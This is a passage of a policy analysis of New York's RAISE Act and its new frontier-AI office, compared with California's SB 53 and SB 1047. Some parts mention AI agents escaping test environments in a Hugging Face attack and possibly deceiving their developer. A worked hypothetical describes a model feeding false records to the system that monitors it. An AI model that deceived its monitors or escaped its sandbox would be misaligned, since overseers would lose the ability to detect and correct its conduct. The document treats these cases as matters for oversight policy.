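Neither Hochul nor the sponsors appear to have said publicly who first proposed DFS. The idea probably entered during the December talks, since the June bill did not mention the department and neither Lapowsky nor City & State describes an office in Hochul's opening proposal. The sponsors seem more likely than Hochul to have proposed a new regulator. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they listed it first among the protections that went beyond California's, and Berman and Oberfield wrote that DFS's role was narrower than the sponsors had hoped. This evidence does not show who picked DFS over the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, which the sponsors had chosen twice before.

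State officials said that the choice of DFS built on the department's existing work, according to a local news report, *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). The most relevant part of that work is DFS's cybersecurity regulation for financial institutions, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) noted when Hochul signed the act. In a later article, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the firm wrote that DFS had led in cybersecurity for almost a decade and might seek a similar role in AI.

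The precedent is useful to an office that must write rules, because DFS has already turned a general concern about security into binding duties for private companies and enforced them. It is less useful for judging how AI models behave, a weakness DFS shares with Cal OES's cybersecurity centre.

The choice also suited Hochul. The office answers to a superintendent she appoints, and developers pay its fees, so she could agree to a regulator without giving up control of it or funding it permanently from the state budget. The sponsors had lost most of their June text, but they gained a regulator that could later go beyond SB 53 without another vote by the legislature. Bores said the final law had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling".

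### The office's place in the department

Legislators created the office through a definition in § 1420, which describes an office within DFS that reports to the superintendent and is tasked with implementing the act (New York State Senate, 2026). They did not name the office or set a minimum staff, qualifications for its head or a term of service. SB 1047 would have reserved seats on its Board for technical experts, but in New York the superintendent decides how much technical knowledge the office needs and can change that decision at any time.

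Under § 1425, the act applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) suggests that this limit could protect the act from a constitutional challenge for burdening commerce between states. The limit matters little for a chatbot on sale nationwide, but it can exclude an unreleased model. If a company trains and tests a model entirely in California and nobody in New York uses it, the office has no right to reports about it, even if a test goes badly.

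### Incident reports and risk summaries

Section 1422 starts the 72-hour clock when a company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or when it learns facts sufficient to support a reasonable belief that one has, whichever comes first. If engineers find such facts at noon on Monday, the report is due by noon on Thursday, even if the company's investigation runs for another month. Reports filed this early will often be incomplete or wrong, but the company may amend them later.

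The sponsors accepted California's four definitions, so New York's shorter deadline applies to the same kinds of incidents. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would raise the same doubt in New York about whether the agents had deceived their developer.

Large developers must also send the office quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally, as in California. A company in California can switch to another reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES, but in New York the office has to agree to the change. It can therefore insist on quarterly summaries from a company whose models worry it. As in California, officials are required to review only the incident reports.

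The New York office has more freedom to pass on what it learns.

| Question | California (Cal OES) | New York (DFS office) |
|---|---|---|
| May it share incident reports with other public bodies? | Yes | Yes |
| May it share summaries of internal-use risk? | No express power | Yes |
| Must it consider telling the Attorney General? | No | Yes, for incident reports and summaries |
| How must it treat trade secrets and security risks when sharing? | It must "strongly consider" them | It may consider them |

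Sharing remains discretionary, and the office may weigh the severity of an incident, continuing risks, legal obligations and the need to coordinate with others. The duty to consider telling the Attorney General is the most useful of these provisions, because the office cannot punish a company for breaking its safety framework. If a quarterly summary revealed such a breach, the office could pass it to the Attorney General, who can sue.

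Legislators exempted reports from New York's public records law even after the office shares them, but that exemption cannot bind another state. If the office sent a report to Illinois, Illinois law would determine whether a journalist could obtain the copy. The office therefore has a reason to agree on confidentiality terms before it shares anything outside New York.

From 1 January 2028 the office must report every year to the Governor, the leaders of both parties in each house, and the senior members of the two technology committees. The report must include anonymised incident data, any developments relevant to the act's purposes, anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes it recommends to the act. The office may recommend a change to any clause, including the definition of a critical safety incident. California splits this work between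 Cal OES, which reports on incidents, and the Department of Technology, which reviews three definitions.

It may also designate a federal reporting standard in place of the state's, using the same procedure as California. Unlike California, New York requires a developer following the federal standard to send the state a copy of each report when filing it with the federal government.

### The disclosure statement

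Under § 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. SB 53 has no equivalent. The statement must give:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business;
- its principal address and the address of each office in New York;
- its major owners;
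- three contacts who will answer questions from the office or other public bodies.

A privately held developer, or one with a privately held parent, must list everyone who holds at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only holders of 50 per cent or more, and most such companies have none. The office would therefore learn much more about the investors behind a private AI company than about those behind a public one, though stock market disclosures may fill part of that gap.

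The company must renew the statement before the two years are up if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed. Legislators told it to leave contact details out of the list but did not mention ownership information, so it is unclear whether the public will see who owns the companies.

This requirement is better described as registration than as a licence, although it comes close to one because operating without a current statement is unlawful. Legislators gave the office no ground for rejecting a complete and truthful statement, and the contents they required have nothing to do with safety, so a company whose models failed every test could file one and keep operating.

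The statement could become more demanding, because it must contain "all the information required by the office", which leaves the office free to add questions to its form. Asking for a company's revenue or the computing used to train its largest model would fit the purpose of identifying who is covered. Requiring safety test results would be harder to defend, since legislators dealt with those in the separate section on transparency reports.

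### The assessment

The charge on developers was new in December. MultiState found no such charge in earlier versions of the RAISE Act or in California's law. It covers all the direct and indirect costs of administering the act, with no cap on the total. Legislators did not define "pro rata shares", so the method DFS chooses could make a company's bill many times larger or smaller. As an invented example, suppose the office cost $4 million a year and four developers had yearly revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion, $9 billion and $1 billion.

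| Developer's revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $1 million | $2.4 million |
| $30 billion | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| $9 billion | $1 million | $360,000 |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $40,000 |

Either method gives developers a reason to report a competitor that has failed to register, since each additional payer reduces everyone else's share. This could help the office, which otherwise relies on companies to identify themselves and may not know a private company's revenue. Because the assessment makes regulated companies pay for every specialist the office hires, they will probably watch its budget closely. The assessment starts with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027, so it cannot pay for preparations before then.

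### The office's penalties and the Attorney General's lawsuits

The office itself has broad enforcement authority only over registration and payment, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes DFS's enforcement authority under the act as broad. All the act's penalties for unsafe or dishonest conduct are in § 1427, and the Attorney General must sue to impose them.

| Conduct | Office, after a hearing (§ 1428) | Attorney General, in court (§ 1427) |
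|---|---|---|
| Not filing a disclosure statement, or not correcting a false one | $1,000 a day | Arguably, as a failure to transmit a required document |
| Not paying the assessment | An amount equal to what is owed | No |
| Not reporting a critical safety incident | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
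| Breaking its own safety framework | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

A company that never registered would owe only $365,000 after a year. The power is still useful because the office can act on its own evidence without waiting for another elected official to take up the case. But if a developer hid an incident, the office could only refer the matter to the Attorney General.

A company's lawyers could exploit two ambiguities in § 1428. Its penalty clause applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", which legislators did not define, although they defined "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The phrase "an amount equal to the assessments owed" could mean either the unpaid bill itself or an additional penalty of the same size.

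The amendments also removed the Attorney General's express power to ask a court for an injunction, which the June bill had included, and § 1427 now provides only for monetary remedies. Under § 1424, the act does not limit remedies in other laws, so the Attorney General could still seek an injunction under those laws, much as California's did when he sued OpenAI under older statutes.

### How far the office's rulemaking reaches

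The first of section 1429's two sentences authorises the office to adopt regulations to implement the act "as needed". This covers forms, procedures and the meaning of vague terms. The office could, for example, define what gives a company a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, explain how to count computing used in fine-tuning, or specify how DFS calculates the pro rata shares.

The second sentence goes further. Under it, the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that this would help safety and transparency. The better reading is that the office may create new duties by regulation, provided that they concern reporting or publishing information. A developer could argue that considering a requirement is not imposing one, and that the office may only study new duties and recommend them in its yearly report. But that reading leaves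 the sentence with almost no effect, because an agency does not need permission to consider something and legislators had already provided for recommendations in § 1422. They also placed the sentence in a section headed "Rulemaking authority", directly after the grant of power to adopt rules.

| Possible regulation | Could the office adopt it? |
|---|---|
| Developers must send their safety frameworks to the office | Yes; § 1429 gives this as an example |
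| Developers must file a fuller report after an incident | Very probably; § 1429 refers to post-incident information |
| Developers must report thefts of model weights that have hurt nobody | Arguable |
| Developers must hire outside auditors | Probably not; an audit is more than a report |
| Developers may not release models that fail safety tests | No; it has nothing to do with reporting |
| The thresholds of 10^26 operations or $500 million change | No; the figures are in the statute |
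| The 72-hour deadline changes | No; the figure is in the statute |

Companies must publish their frameworks but can redact trade secrets and security details. They have to keep the redacted material for five years, but legislators gave no office the right to see it. The June bill gave two offices access on request. A regulation requiring companies to submit the unredacted framework would restore part of that access.

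The theft of weights matters most because it is the widest gap in both states' definitions. The office cannot rewrite the definition of a critical safety incident, but it could create a separate duty to report thefts. The list of examples in § 1429 supports this because it is expressly not exhaustive, as does the legislators' declaration in § 1 that timely reporting keeps public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". A developer could object that the June bill covered thefts, that legislators gave up that wording in the December agreement, and that an agency should not restore it by regulation. This objection is strong against a rule that copied the whole June list, but weaker against a narrow rule on stolen weights, because the same agreement gave the office its power to add reporting duties.

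SB 1047 and the July 2025 drafts of SB 53 would each have named an office to change the definition of the covered models or companies, but § 1429 has no similar provision. The New York office can only recommend a new threshold, and its first yearly report is not due until 2028. It has a little room to interpret the current threshold, for instance in deciding which of a company's training runs count towards 10^26 operations. But it could not count the computing used to train a larger model towards the total for a smaller one that learned from its output, because that would bring back the distillation clause that legislators dropped.

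The industry's main request was that New York match California, and Tech:NYC (2025), the New York technology industry's lobbying group, welcomed the agreement as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". The two states' laws could still diverge under section 1429, since each new reporting duty would move New York away from California. But legislators did not require the office to adopt any regulations and set no deadline for the first, so the laws could also stay nearly identical for years.

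Whether a new duty would carry a penalty depends on its form. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to transmit a document required "under this article", which probably includes a document that the office requires by regulation. That wording would not cover a duty to telephone the office or to let its staff inspect a laboratory, and § 1428 provides no penalty for breaking such a duty either. The office therefore has good reason to make any new requirement a written report.

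## New York's office starts work, April to December 2026

Governor Hochul signed the final text of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, which left DFS about nine months to set up an office before the law took effect. By the end of November the office had a name, a deputy director and an online portal where developers could register. Hochul had also launched a university research centre to help review developers' safety frameworks, and the Attorney General had formed a unit to sue companies that broke the law.

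### How the office became DIGIT

In her State of the State address on 13 January, Hochul proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust as the state's "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance". The National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) reported that the office would coordinate work on issues such as social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots, and that Hochul gave no details of its structure or authority. According to the Business Council of New York State's *2026 State of the State Summary* (2026), the office would devise new approaches to online safety and ensure consistent enforcement.

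This was a much wider job than the one in S8828, which Senator Gounardes had introduced five days earlier. His bill described an unnamed DFS office that would only implement the RAISE Act. The Governor's staff later treated the two as one office. In July, *Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, from the New York Governor's Office, presented DIGIT as a general digital safety body that would "first focus on regulating large frontier AI developers".

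The RAISE Act gives the office powers over frontier developers only, so work under DIGIT's wider mandate, such as on social media or pricing algorithms, would have to rest on other laws or on the cooperation of other agencies. The act also limits DFS's assessment to the cost of administering the act. If a DIGIT lawyer spent half the week on children's social media accounts, DFS could not bill OpenAI or Anthropic for that half. The office will need separate accounts for its two jobs and another source of money for the wider one.

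### Staff and money

For almost six months, staff from existing agencies did the preparatory work. According to WRFA, Hochul put DFS, the state's IT office and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services to work on the act immediately after signing it. The act's sponsors had originally chosen the Division to receive incident reports. DFS contributed employees with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI.

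DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that Hochul introduced Marc Gilman, Deputy Director for the RAISE Act, at a news conference in Manhattan on the 21st, with the act's two sponsors and Attorney General Letitia James. Neither Spangler nor WRFA named a director above him. Gilman is a technology lawyer and adjunct professor who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. He was previously head of compliance at Theta Lake, a Californian AI security company.

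Gilman had 102 days before the act took effect. His background suits the office's first tasks, which were to write forms, explain deadlines to companies' lawyers and decide whether to draft regulations. He has also worked for organizations subject to such rules. His published biography doesn't suggest that he could judge alone whether a developer's tests showed that a model had deceived the developer. DIGIT will need other people for that, and Hochul said in September that more full-time staff would join in the following weeks and months.

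The Ukrainian financial news site Finance.ua reported in *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* that the state budget included $10.4 million to implement the act, for IT systems and staff, and that the administration had not yet said how many people the office would employ. Spangler and WRFA covered the same announcement without mentioning the sum, and no official document or major outlet is known to have confirmed the figure.

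DFS needed another source of money in 2026 because it could not charge developers before 1 January 2027. If the reported figure is right, it gives a rough idea of what developers might pay later. If the office cost $10.4 million in a full year and six developers split the bill equally, each would owe about $1.7 million, more than the maximum penalty for a first violation of the act. Later years might cost less because DFS would not have to build its IT systems again.

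### The RAISE Portal

DIGIT's registration site, the RAISE Portal, opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). DFS directed large developers to finish registering by 1 January 2027, though early coverage had suggested that registration would become compulsory in November.

To register, a developer sets up access to the portal, confirms that the person using it may act for the company, and submits the disclosure statement with its ownership and contact details. From January, the office will also receive incident reports through a secure portal, and the public will be able to report suspected incidents to it.

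DFS has published guidance for developers that adds one deadline to those in the statute. A compliance guide in the National Law Review summarises the guidance.

| Task | Deadline | Who set the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Register and file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 | Legislators, through the act's effective date; DFS repeats it |
| Report a critical safety incident to DIGIT | 72 hours | Legislators |
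| Warn a suitable authority of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Legislators |
| Send a summary of risks from internal use | 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule in writing | DFS, in guidance |
| Renew the disclosure statement | At least every two years | Legislators |

Under DFS's guidance, a company that gives the 24-hour warning must still file the 72-hour report. If engineers discovered that a model was helping someone attack a hospital, the company would have to alert the police or a similar body within a day and also file the report with DIGIT.

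Under the 30-day rule, DIGIT could receive a summary almost four months after the assessment it covers. If a company assessed a dangerous internal use of its model on 2 January 2027 and filed for the first quarter, the summary would be due on 30 April. The summaries will be more useful for spotting trends across companies, because every developer on the standard schedule will report on the same three months. It is less clear whether companies must file in January for the last quarter of 2026, which ended before the act took effect. The National Law Review's guide advises them to confirm the period with DFS.

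Guidance does not normally bind companies, so a developer that filed on the forty-fifth day could argue that it had met the statute's quarterly requirement. The Attorney General would then have to persuade a court that it had not. DIGIT could make the deadline binding by putting it in a regulation under § 1429.

The same choice arises for assessments. The National Law Review's guide, which appeared after 17 November, cites the statute and DFS guidance but no regulation. It advises developers to put the assessment in their calendars but gives no formula, amount or payment date. A company relying on it could not have estimated its 2027 bill, six weeks or less before the charge began.

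The Paypers, a payments news site, reported that New York may act against companies that do not register, but that a state spokesperson declined to explain how. The statute sets a penalty of $1,000 a day. Finding the companies is harder. Outsiders can be fairly sure that OpenAI and Anthropic are above both thresholds, but a foreign developer with no office in New York, or a private company with unpublished accounts, may be able to claim that it falls below one of them.

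The National Law Review's guide recommends that every company write a memorandum recording its computing assumptions, its affiliates' revenue and its connections with New York. The memorandum would be the best evidence for testing a company's claim that it is exempt. But the law gives DIGIT no express power to demand one from an unregistered company, so DIGIT would probably have to ask the Attorney General to investigate.

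### The research centre at Binghamton University

On the day the portal opened, Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). She had announced the centre in January, with $55 million in funding. According to the New York Governor's Office's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, $30 million of this came from donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate and co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg. SUNY added $25 million in research capital, which usually pays for buildings and equipment.

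The January announcement described a research institute whose goal, according to SUNY, was foundational technical research into the safety, security and transparency of AI. In November Hochul added work closer to supervision. The centre will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and, The Paypers reported, work with DIGIT to review developers' safety frameworks.

More than 80 New York scientists will contribute, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. They will use the computers of Empire AI, a university consortium with about $340 million in public money and $160 million in private investment. Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) named Greg Morrisett, dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who leads research at Columbia University, as interim directors.

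Both are computer scientists, with technical knowledge that the office's first hire does not obviously have. In CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, Morrisett's example of the centre's work was using formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that software does what it should) to stop AI agents from escaping their test environments. The Hugging Face attack in July began with such an escape.

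Reviewing frameworks could prevent disputes like the one over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about ambiguous wording in the company's framework. A specialist at Binghamton might notice such wording when the framework was published, and DIGIT could ask the company what it meant before the next release.

The review would not force a company to do anything. If a developer promised little in its framework and kept that promise, the centre could criticise it, but the Attorney General would have a weak case. By contrast, an Illinois law that takes effect at the start of 2027 will require independent audits of compliance.

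The researchers may also have too little access. Engadget noted that they can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act will force more disclosure but will not give them access to unreleased models. This is a serious limit, because one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. The centre can still test publicly available models and run experiments on open models that it downloads.

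DIGIT could help by sharing the incident reports and risk summaries it receives. It may pass them to "other governmental entities", and a public university such as Binghamton might qualify. Cornell and Columbia are private, so DIGIT probably could not show a confidential report to the interim directors on that basis alone. The centre would also have to work from the redacted frameworks unless DIGIT required the full ones by regulation and found a lawful way to share them.

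It is also unclear how the reviews would be funded. Secunda's gift and the SUNY capital are fixed sums, but reviewing every framework would be a yearly expense, because developers must revisit their frameworks at least annually. DFS could argue that paying the centre is a cost of administering the act and include it in the assessment. Developers would then be paying for outside experts to criticise their frameworks, and they would probably ask for a say in how often the reviews took place.

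### The Attorney General's ASSET Unit

DIGIT can punish only failures to register and pay, so enforcement of the rest of the RAISE Act depends on Attorney General James. Her office also helped draft the act, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. In September, James issued an alert urging people in the AI industry to report dangerous or illegal conduct through her office's confidential whistleblower portal. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers, so an engineer who used the portal could not rely on the act if the company retaliated.

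On 17 November, the day after California sued OpenAI, James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, or ASSET Unit. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) places it in the office's Economic Justice Division, where it will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, develop policy proposals and provide technical expertise for investigations elsewhere in the office.

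Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) said the ASSET Unit was apparently the first state enforcement team to focus solely on AI. California's Attorney General had described his own AI oversight programme nine months earlier, so the claim depends on how formal a team has to be to count. The ASSET Unit was still hiring lawyers at the end of November, about five weeks before the act took effect.

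Frontier developers will be only part of the unit's work. James also listed New York's laws on companion chatbots, disclosure of AI-generated performers in advertising, intimate images shared without consent, and data security. These laws cover far more companies than the RAISE Act and are likely to produce more complaints, because people notice a chatbot harming a child more readily than a missing safety report. The unit could therefore spend most of its time on other cases unless DIGIT, employees or the press bring it evidence about frontier models.

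The wide remit also has an advantage, because the ASSET Unit could look for a case even when a developer might have nothing to report to DIGIT, such as if an AI agent broke into a New York company without hurting anyone. The SHIELD Act, the data security law, is already in force and has no computing or revenue threshold like the RAISE Act's. Mondaq's article also lists the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act among the laws that James intends to use against hacking.

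Two new groups of New York officials now need to understand frontier models, DIGIT under the Governor and the ASSET Unit under the elected Attorney General. DIGIT will hold the incident reports and summaries, while the ASSET Unit will hold employees' complaints and be able to sue. DIGIT must consider telling the Attorney General what it receives, but the act does not require the Attorney General to tell DIGIT about complaints.

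### Is a financial regulator the right home?

When Hochul announced the agreement on the act in December 2025, DFS's acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, called the department a leader in rules for the responsible adoption of AI by financial companies, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. That experience is relevant, but it concerns firms that use AI. Checking how an insurer uses an algorithm to set prices does not teach a supervisor how to tell whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

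The better argument for DFS is that it has twice written detailed rules for a new technology. In 2015 it created a licence, usually called the BitLicense, for companies that hold, exchange or transmit virtual currency for New Yorkers. In 2017 it adopted a cybersecurity regulation for banks, insurers and the other firms it licenses. The 2017 rule resembles the RAISE Act in requiring each firm to assess its own risks, build a security programme around them and notify DFS within 72 hours of certain incidents. DFS therefore already has staff who know how to follow up on brief, early reports from companies.

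DFS's record also rests on powers that DIGIT lacks.

| Question | Virtual currency licence (2015) | Cybersecurity rule (2017) | RAISE Act (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company need DFS's approval to operate? | Yes | Yes, since the rule covers firms that DFS already authorises | No, only a current disclosure statement |
| Can DFS examine the company's records and systems? | Yes | Yes | No express power |
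| Can DFS itself penalise unsafe conduct? | Yes | Yes | No, the Attorney General must sue |

A bank answers DFS's questions fully because DFS can examine it and, as a last resort, threaten to revoke its licence. An AI developer that gave DIGIT a vague answer about an incident would risk little more than a referral to the Attorney General. DFS's reputation may earn it some cooperation at first, but it cannot supervise AI companies as it does banks unless legislators give it similar powers.

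Several exchanges stopped serving New Yorkers in 2015 instead of applying for the state's virtual currency licence, and companies complained for years that the process was slow and expensive. AI developers have much less reason to leave, because registration needs no approval and costs little compared with losing New York customers. DIGIT could cause a similar problem only if it made its reporting rules far heavier than California's.

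DFS has long charged the industries it supervises, and assessments on banks and insurers fund most of its work. In 2023 it issued a regulation extending these assessments to licensed virtual currency companies, eight years after it created their licence. The RAISE Act authorised assessments on AI developers from the start, so DIGIT should not have to borrow from the fees of unrelated industries for long. The virtual currency precedent also suggests that DFS may set its formula for AI developers in a regulation, which would let them comment on it first.

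In testimony to the State Assembly, a superintendent of the New York Department of Financial Services promised to make policy with legislators, consumer advocates, local officials and industry, and described new performance targets and better management of the department's knowledge. Although this is the department's own account, the commitments would help DIGIT because it is a small office that may see only a few incidents a year and would lose much of what it had learned each time an employee left.

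Another advantage is DFS's connection with other states' regulators. Narayan proposed sharing reports through the financial regulators' platform, where an emergency agency would have had no obvious place.

### Objections over cost and secrecy

Federal officials object more to New York having its own regulator than to DFS itself. After Gilman's appointment, a White House official told Newsday that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". President Trump's executive order of December 2025 had already created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflicted with his policy. Hochul called the President's approach "an abdication of responsibility of epic proportions", and her spokesperson told the White House that she would use every tool available to protect New Yorkers.

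Neither reply addresses the cost to companies. Crowell & Moring's lawyers come closer to doing so when they write that the laws of New York, California and Illinois together form a de facto national standard. This is largely right for incident reports in New York and California, because the two states' definitions match and a company that meets New York's deadline will also meet California's. The company must still file twice and pay a New York assessment that California does not impose.

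The objection would become stronger if New York went further on its own. Hochul said in September that the state could look into safeguards such as an emergency "kill switch" for models that act out of control. DIGIT could not require one by regulation, because its extra powers concern reporting and publication. The companies could therefore fight the proposal in the legislature.

Secrecy is harder to defend in the office's first year. Until DIGIT's first yearly report in 2028, New Yorkers may have no official figure for how many incidents companies have reported, although they will be able to read the developers' own frameworks and transparency reports. Confidentiality makes sense because a report explaining how someone stole a model's weights could help others steal them. A count of reports would not carry that risk, and the act's requirement for a yearly report does not prevent DIGIT from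 publishing a count sooner.

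## Rulemaking, money and expertise compared

The table below compares the Board of Frontier Models, Cal OES and DIGIT. The Board's entries come from the final version of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

| | Board of Frontier Models (SB 1047) | Cal OES (SB 53) | DIGIT (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nine-member board inside GovOps | Existing emergency agency under one director | New office inside DFS, reporting to the superintendent |
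| Who appoints | Governor five members, Speaker two, Senate Rules Committee two | Governor appoints the director | Governor appoints the superintendent; the act does not say who picks DIGIT's head |
| Scope of rules | Approves or rejects GovOps's regulations on thresholds and audits, and its guidance | Only to accept a federal reporting standard | Whatever the act needs, plus extra reporting or publication duties |
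| Source of money | None named | State budget; no money in the act | Assessment on large developers |
| Required expertise | Seven of nine seats need a set background | None | None |
| Power to penalise | None | None | $1,000 a day for not registering, and a sum equal to unpaid assessments |
| Duty to publish | None | Yearly incident report, from 2027 | List of registered developers; yearly incident report with recommendations, from 2028 |

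None of the three could fine a company for running an unsafe model. The duties to publish are also weaker than the table suggests. Cal OES must send its yearly report to the Governor and the Legislature, and DIGIT must send its report to the Governor and legislative leaders. Neither statute requires the office to put the report online, although WRFA describes New York's report as public.

### One incident under three laws

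Suppose a company has $2 billion in yearly revenue, and its staff in California and New York use an unreleased frontier model to write the company's own software. At 9:00 on Monday 4 January 2027, the company concludes that the model has been giving false records to the system that monitors it. No test prompted the behaviour, and the company accepts that it materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody is hurt. The middle column of the next table shows what would happen if California had enacted SB 1047 and the model had cost more than $100 million to train.

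| Question | SB 53 | SB 1047, if enacted | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must the company tell? | Cal OES | California's Attorney General | DIGIT |
| By when? | Tuesday 19 January | 9:00 on Thursday 7 January | 9:00 on Thursday 7 January |
| What may the recipient do? | Review the report and pass it on | Demand the full safety protocol and audit report, and go to court | Review the report, pass it on, and put questions to the company's contact |
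| Who can sue the company? | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| What could the lawsuit be about? | A missing or late report, a false statement, or a breach of the company's own framework | The same kinds of failure, and use of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | The same as SB 53 |

The start of each deadline depends on what the company knew and when. Under the RAISE Act and SB 1047, the 72 hours would have started earlier if engineers had found enough over the weekend to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. SB 53 counts 15 days from "discovering" the incident but does not define "discovering", so the company could argue that it discovered the incident on Monday.

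The 24-hour alert would not apply, because deception alone poses no imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 1047 had no separate deadline for emergencies.

Once the report arrives, Cal OES cannot demand the false records or tell the company to stop using the model. DIGIT can at least question the contact person the company named when it registered, since the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes that person responsible for "receiving inquiries". The act sets no deadline for an answer.

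DIGIT would have the report twelve days before the deadline for reporting to Cal OES. DIGIT could send California a copy, but no one is required to. Legislators in both states would probably first see the incident in a yearly total on 1 January 2028, because Cal OES's 2027 report was due three days before the company reached its conclusion.

SB 1047 would have treated the same facts differently because it regulated the use of the model as well as the reporting. Its final text would have barred a developer from using a covered model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Writing the company's software is none of those things, so the Attorney General could have asked a judge that week to stop the work. The company's safety protocol would have had to describe when it would shut the model down, so the Attorney General could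 also have checked whether the company had followed its own conditions.

The penalty for a first violation could also have reached $50 million, against $1 million under either current law, if the computing for the model had cost $500 million and the violation had posed an imminent threat to public safety. But the Attorney General would have had to prove the threat, which is difficult when the main evidence is records that the model had falsified.

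The Board would have had no part in this, because it had no right to see incident reports.

Members of the public cannot sue under SB 53 or the RAISE Act for a missing report, but a covered employee can sue under SB 53 if the company punishes them for raising concerns. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. SB 1047 would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers too.

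### Changing the rules after the incident

If officials decided that a short statement was not enough and that a company should send the relevant monitoring records within 30 days of its first report, DIGIT could propose this as a regulation under § 1429. The proposal would have to go through notice and comment, as Davis Polk notes. New York normally allows at least 60 days for comments, so a rule proposed in February could be in force by the summer. State agencies can adopt temporary emergency rules in urgent cases.

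Cal OES could only ask companies to send the records voluntarily, because requiring them to do so would take an act of the Legislature. That act could take effect immediately if it passed both houses by a two-thirds vote.

Under SB 1047, GovOps could not have changed what went into an incident report either. With the Board's approval, it could have required auditors to check whether a model could alter its own monitoring records. That would have been a good use of the Board's expertise, but the Board would have had to learn about the incident first, and the next yearly regulation would not have been due until January 2028.

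### Dividing $10.4 million

Finance.ua reported an unconfirmed figure of $10.4 million for implementing the RAISE Act. If DFS charged five large developers equal shares of that amount, each would pay $2.08 million. Five is a plausible number, since advocacy groups sued five frontier companies in California in November.

If DFS split the sum by revenue instead, it would have to decide whose revenue to count. A big technology group that owns an AI developer may get most of its revenue from advertising or online shopping. The table uses five invented developers with a combined group revenue of $800 billion, including $200 billion from AI models.

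| Developer | Group revenue | AI revenue | Equal shares | Split by group revenue | Split by AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, part of a large group | $400 billion | $40 billion | $2.08 million | $5.2 million | $2.08 million |
| B, part of a large group | $260 billion | $20 billion | $2.08 million | $3.38 million | $1.04 million |
| C, AI only | $80 billion | $80 billion | $2.08 million | $1.04 million | $4.16 million |
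| D, AI only | $59 billion | $59 billion | $2.08 million | $767,000 | $3.07 million |
| E, AI only | $1 billion | $1 billion | $2.08 million | $13,000 | $52,000 |

Developer C would pay four times as much under a split by AI revenue as under one by group revenue. Equal shares would burden Developer E most, costing it about 0.2 per cent of its revenue. They would cost a company just above the $500 million threshold about 0.4 per cent.

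No published rule appears to set the base for DFS's charges to AI developers. For insurers, the state's Financial Services Law names the base, which is the premiums they collect. Because the AI statute doesn't name one, DFS is free to choose, and a developer that disliked the choice would have little in the text to support its objection.

Equal shares would be the easiest method, because DFS would only need a list of payers. If DFS used group revenue, it would need figures that the disclosure statement does not expressly cover, though DIGIT can add questions to the form. AI revenue would probably be the fairest measure of who creates the work, but DFS would have to decide how much of a search engine's or an office suite's income comes from the model inside it.

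The $10.4 million may also be a poor estimate of the first bill. New York's budget year runs from April to March, so if the money belongs to the current year, only the last three months of that year fall after the act takes effect.

### Boards and single heads

In *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005), the economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan tested the common belief that committees decide better but more slowly. Students worked alone and in groups of five to notice when the mix of coloured balls in a computerised urn had changed, and to set interest rates in a simulated economy. The groups did better on both tasks and needed no more information before deciding.

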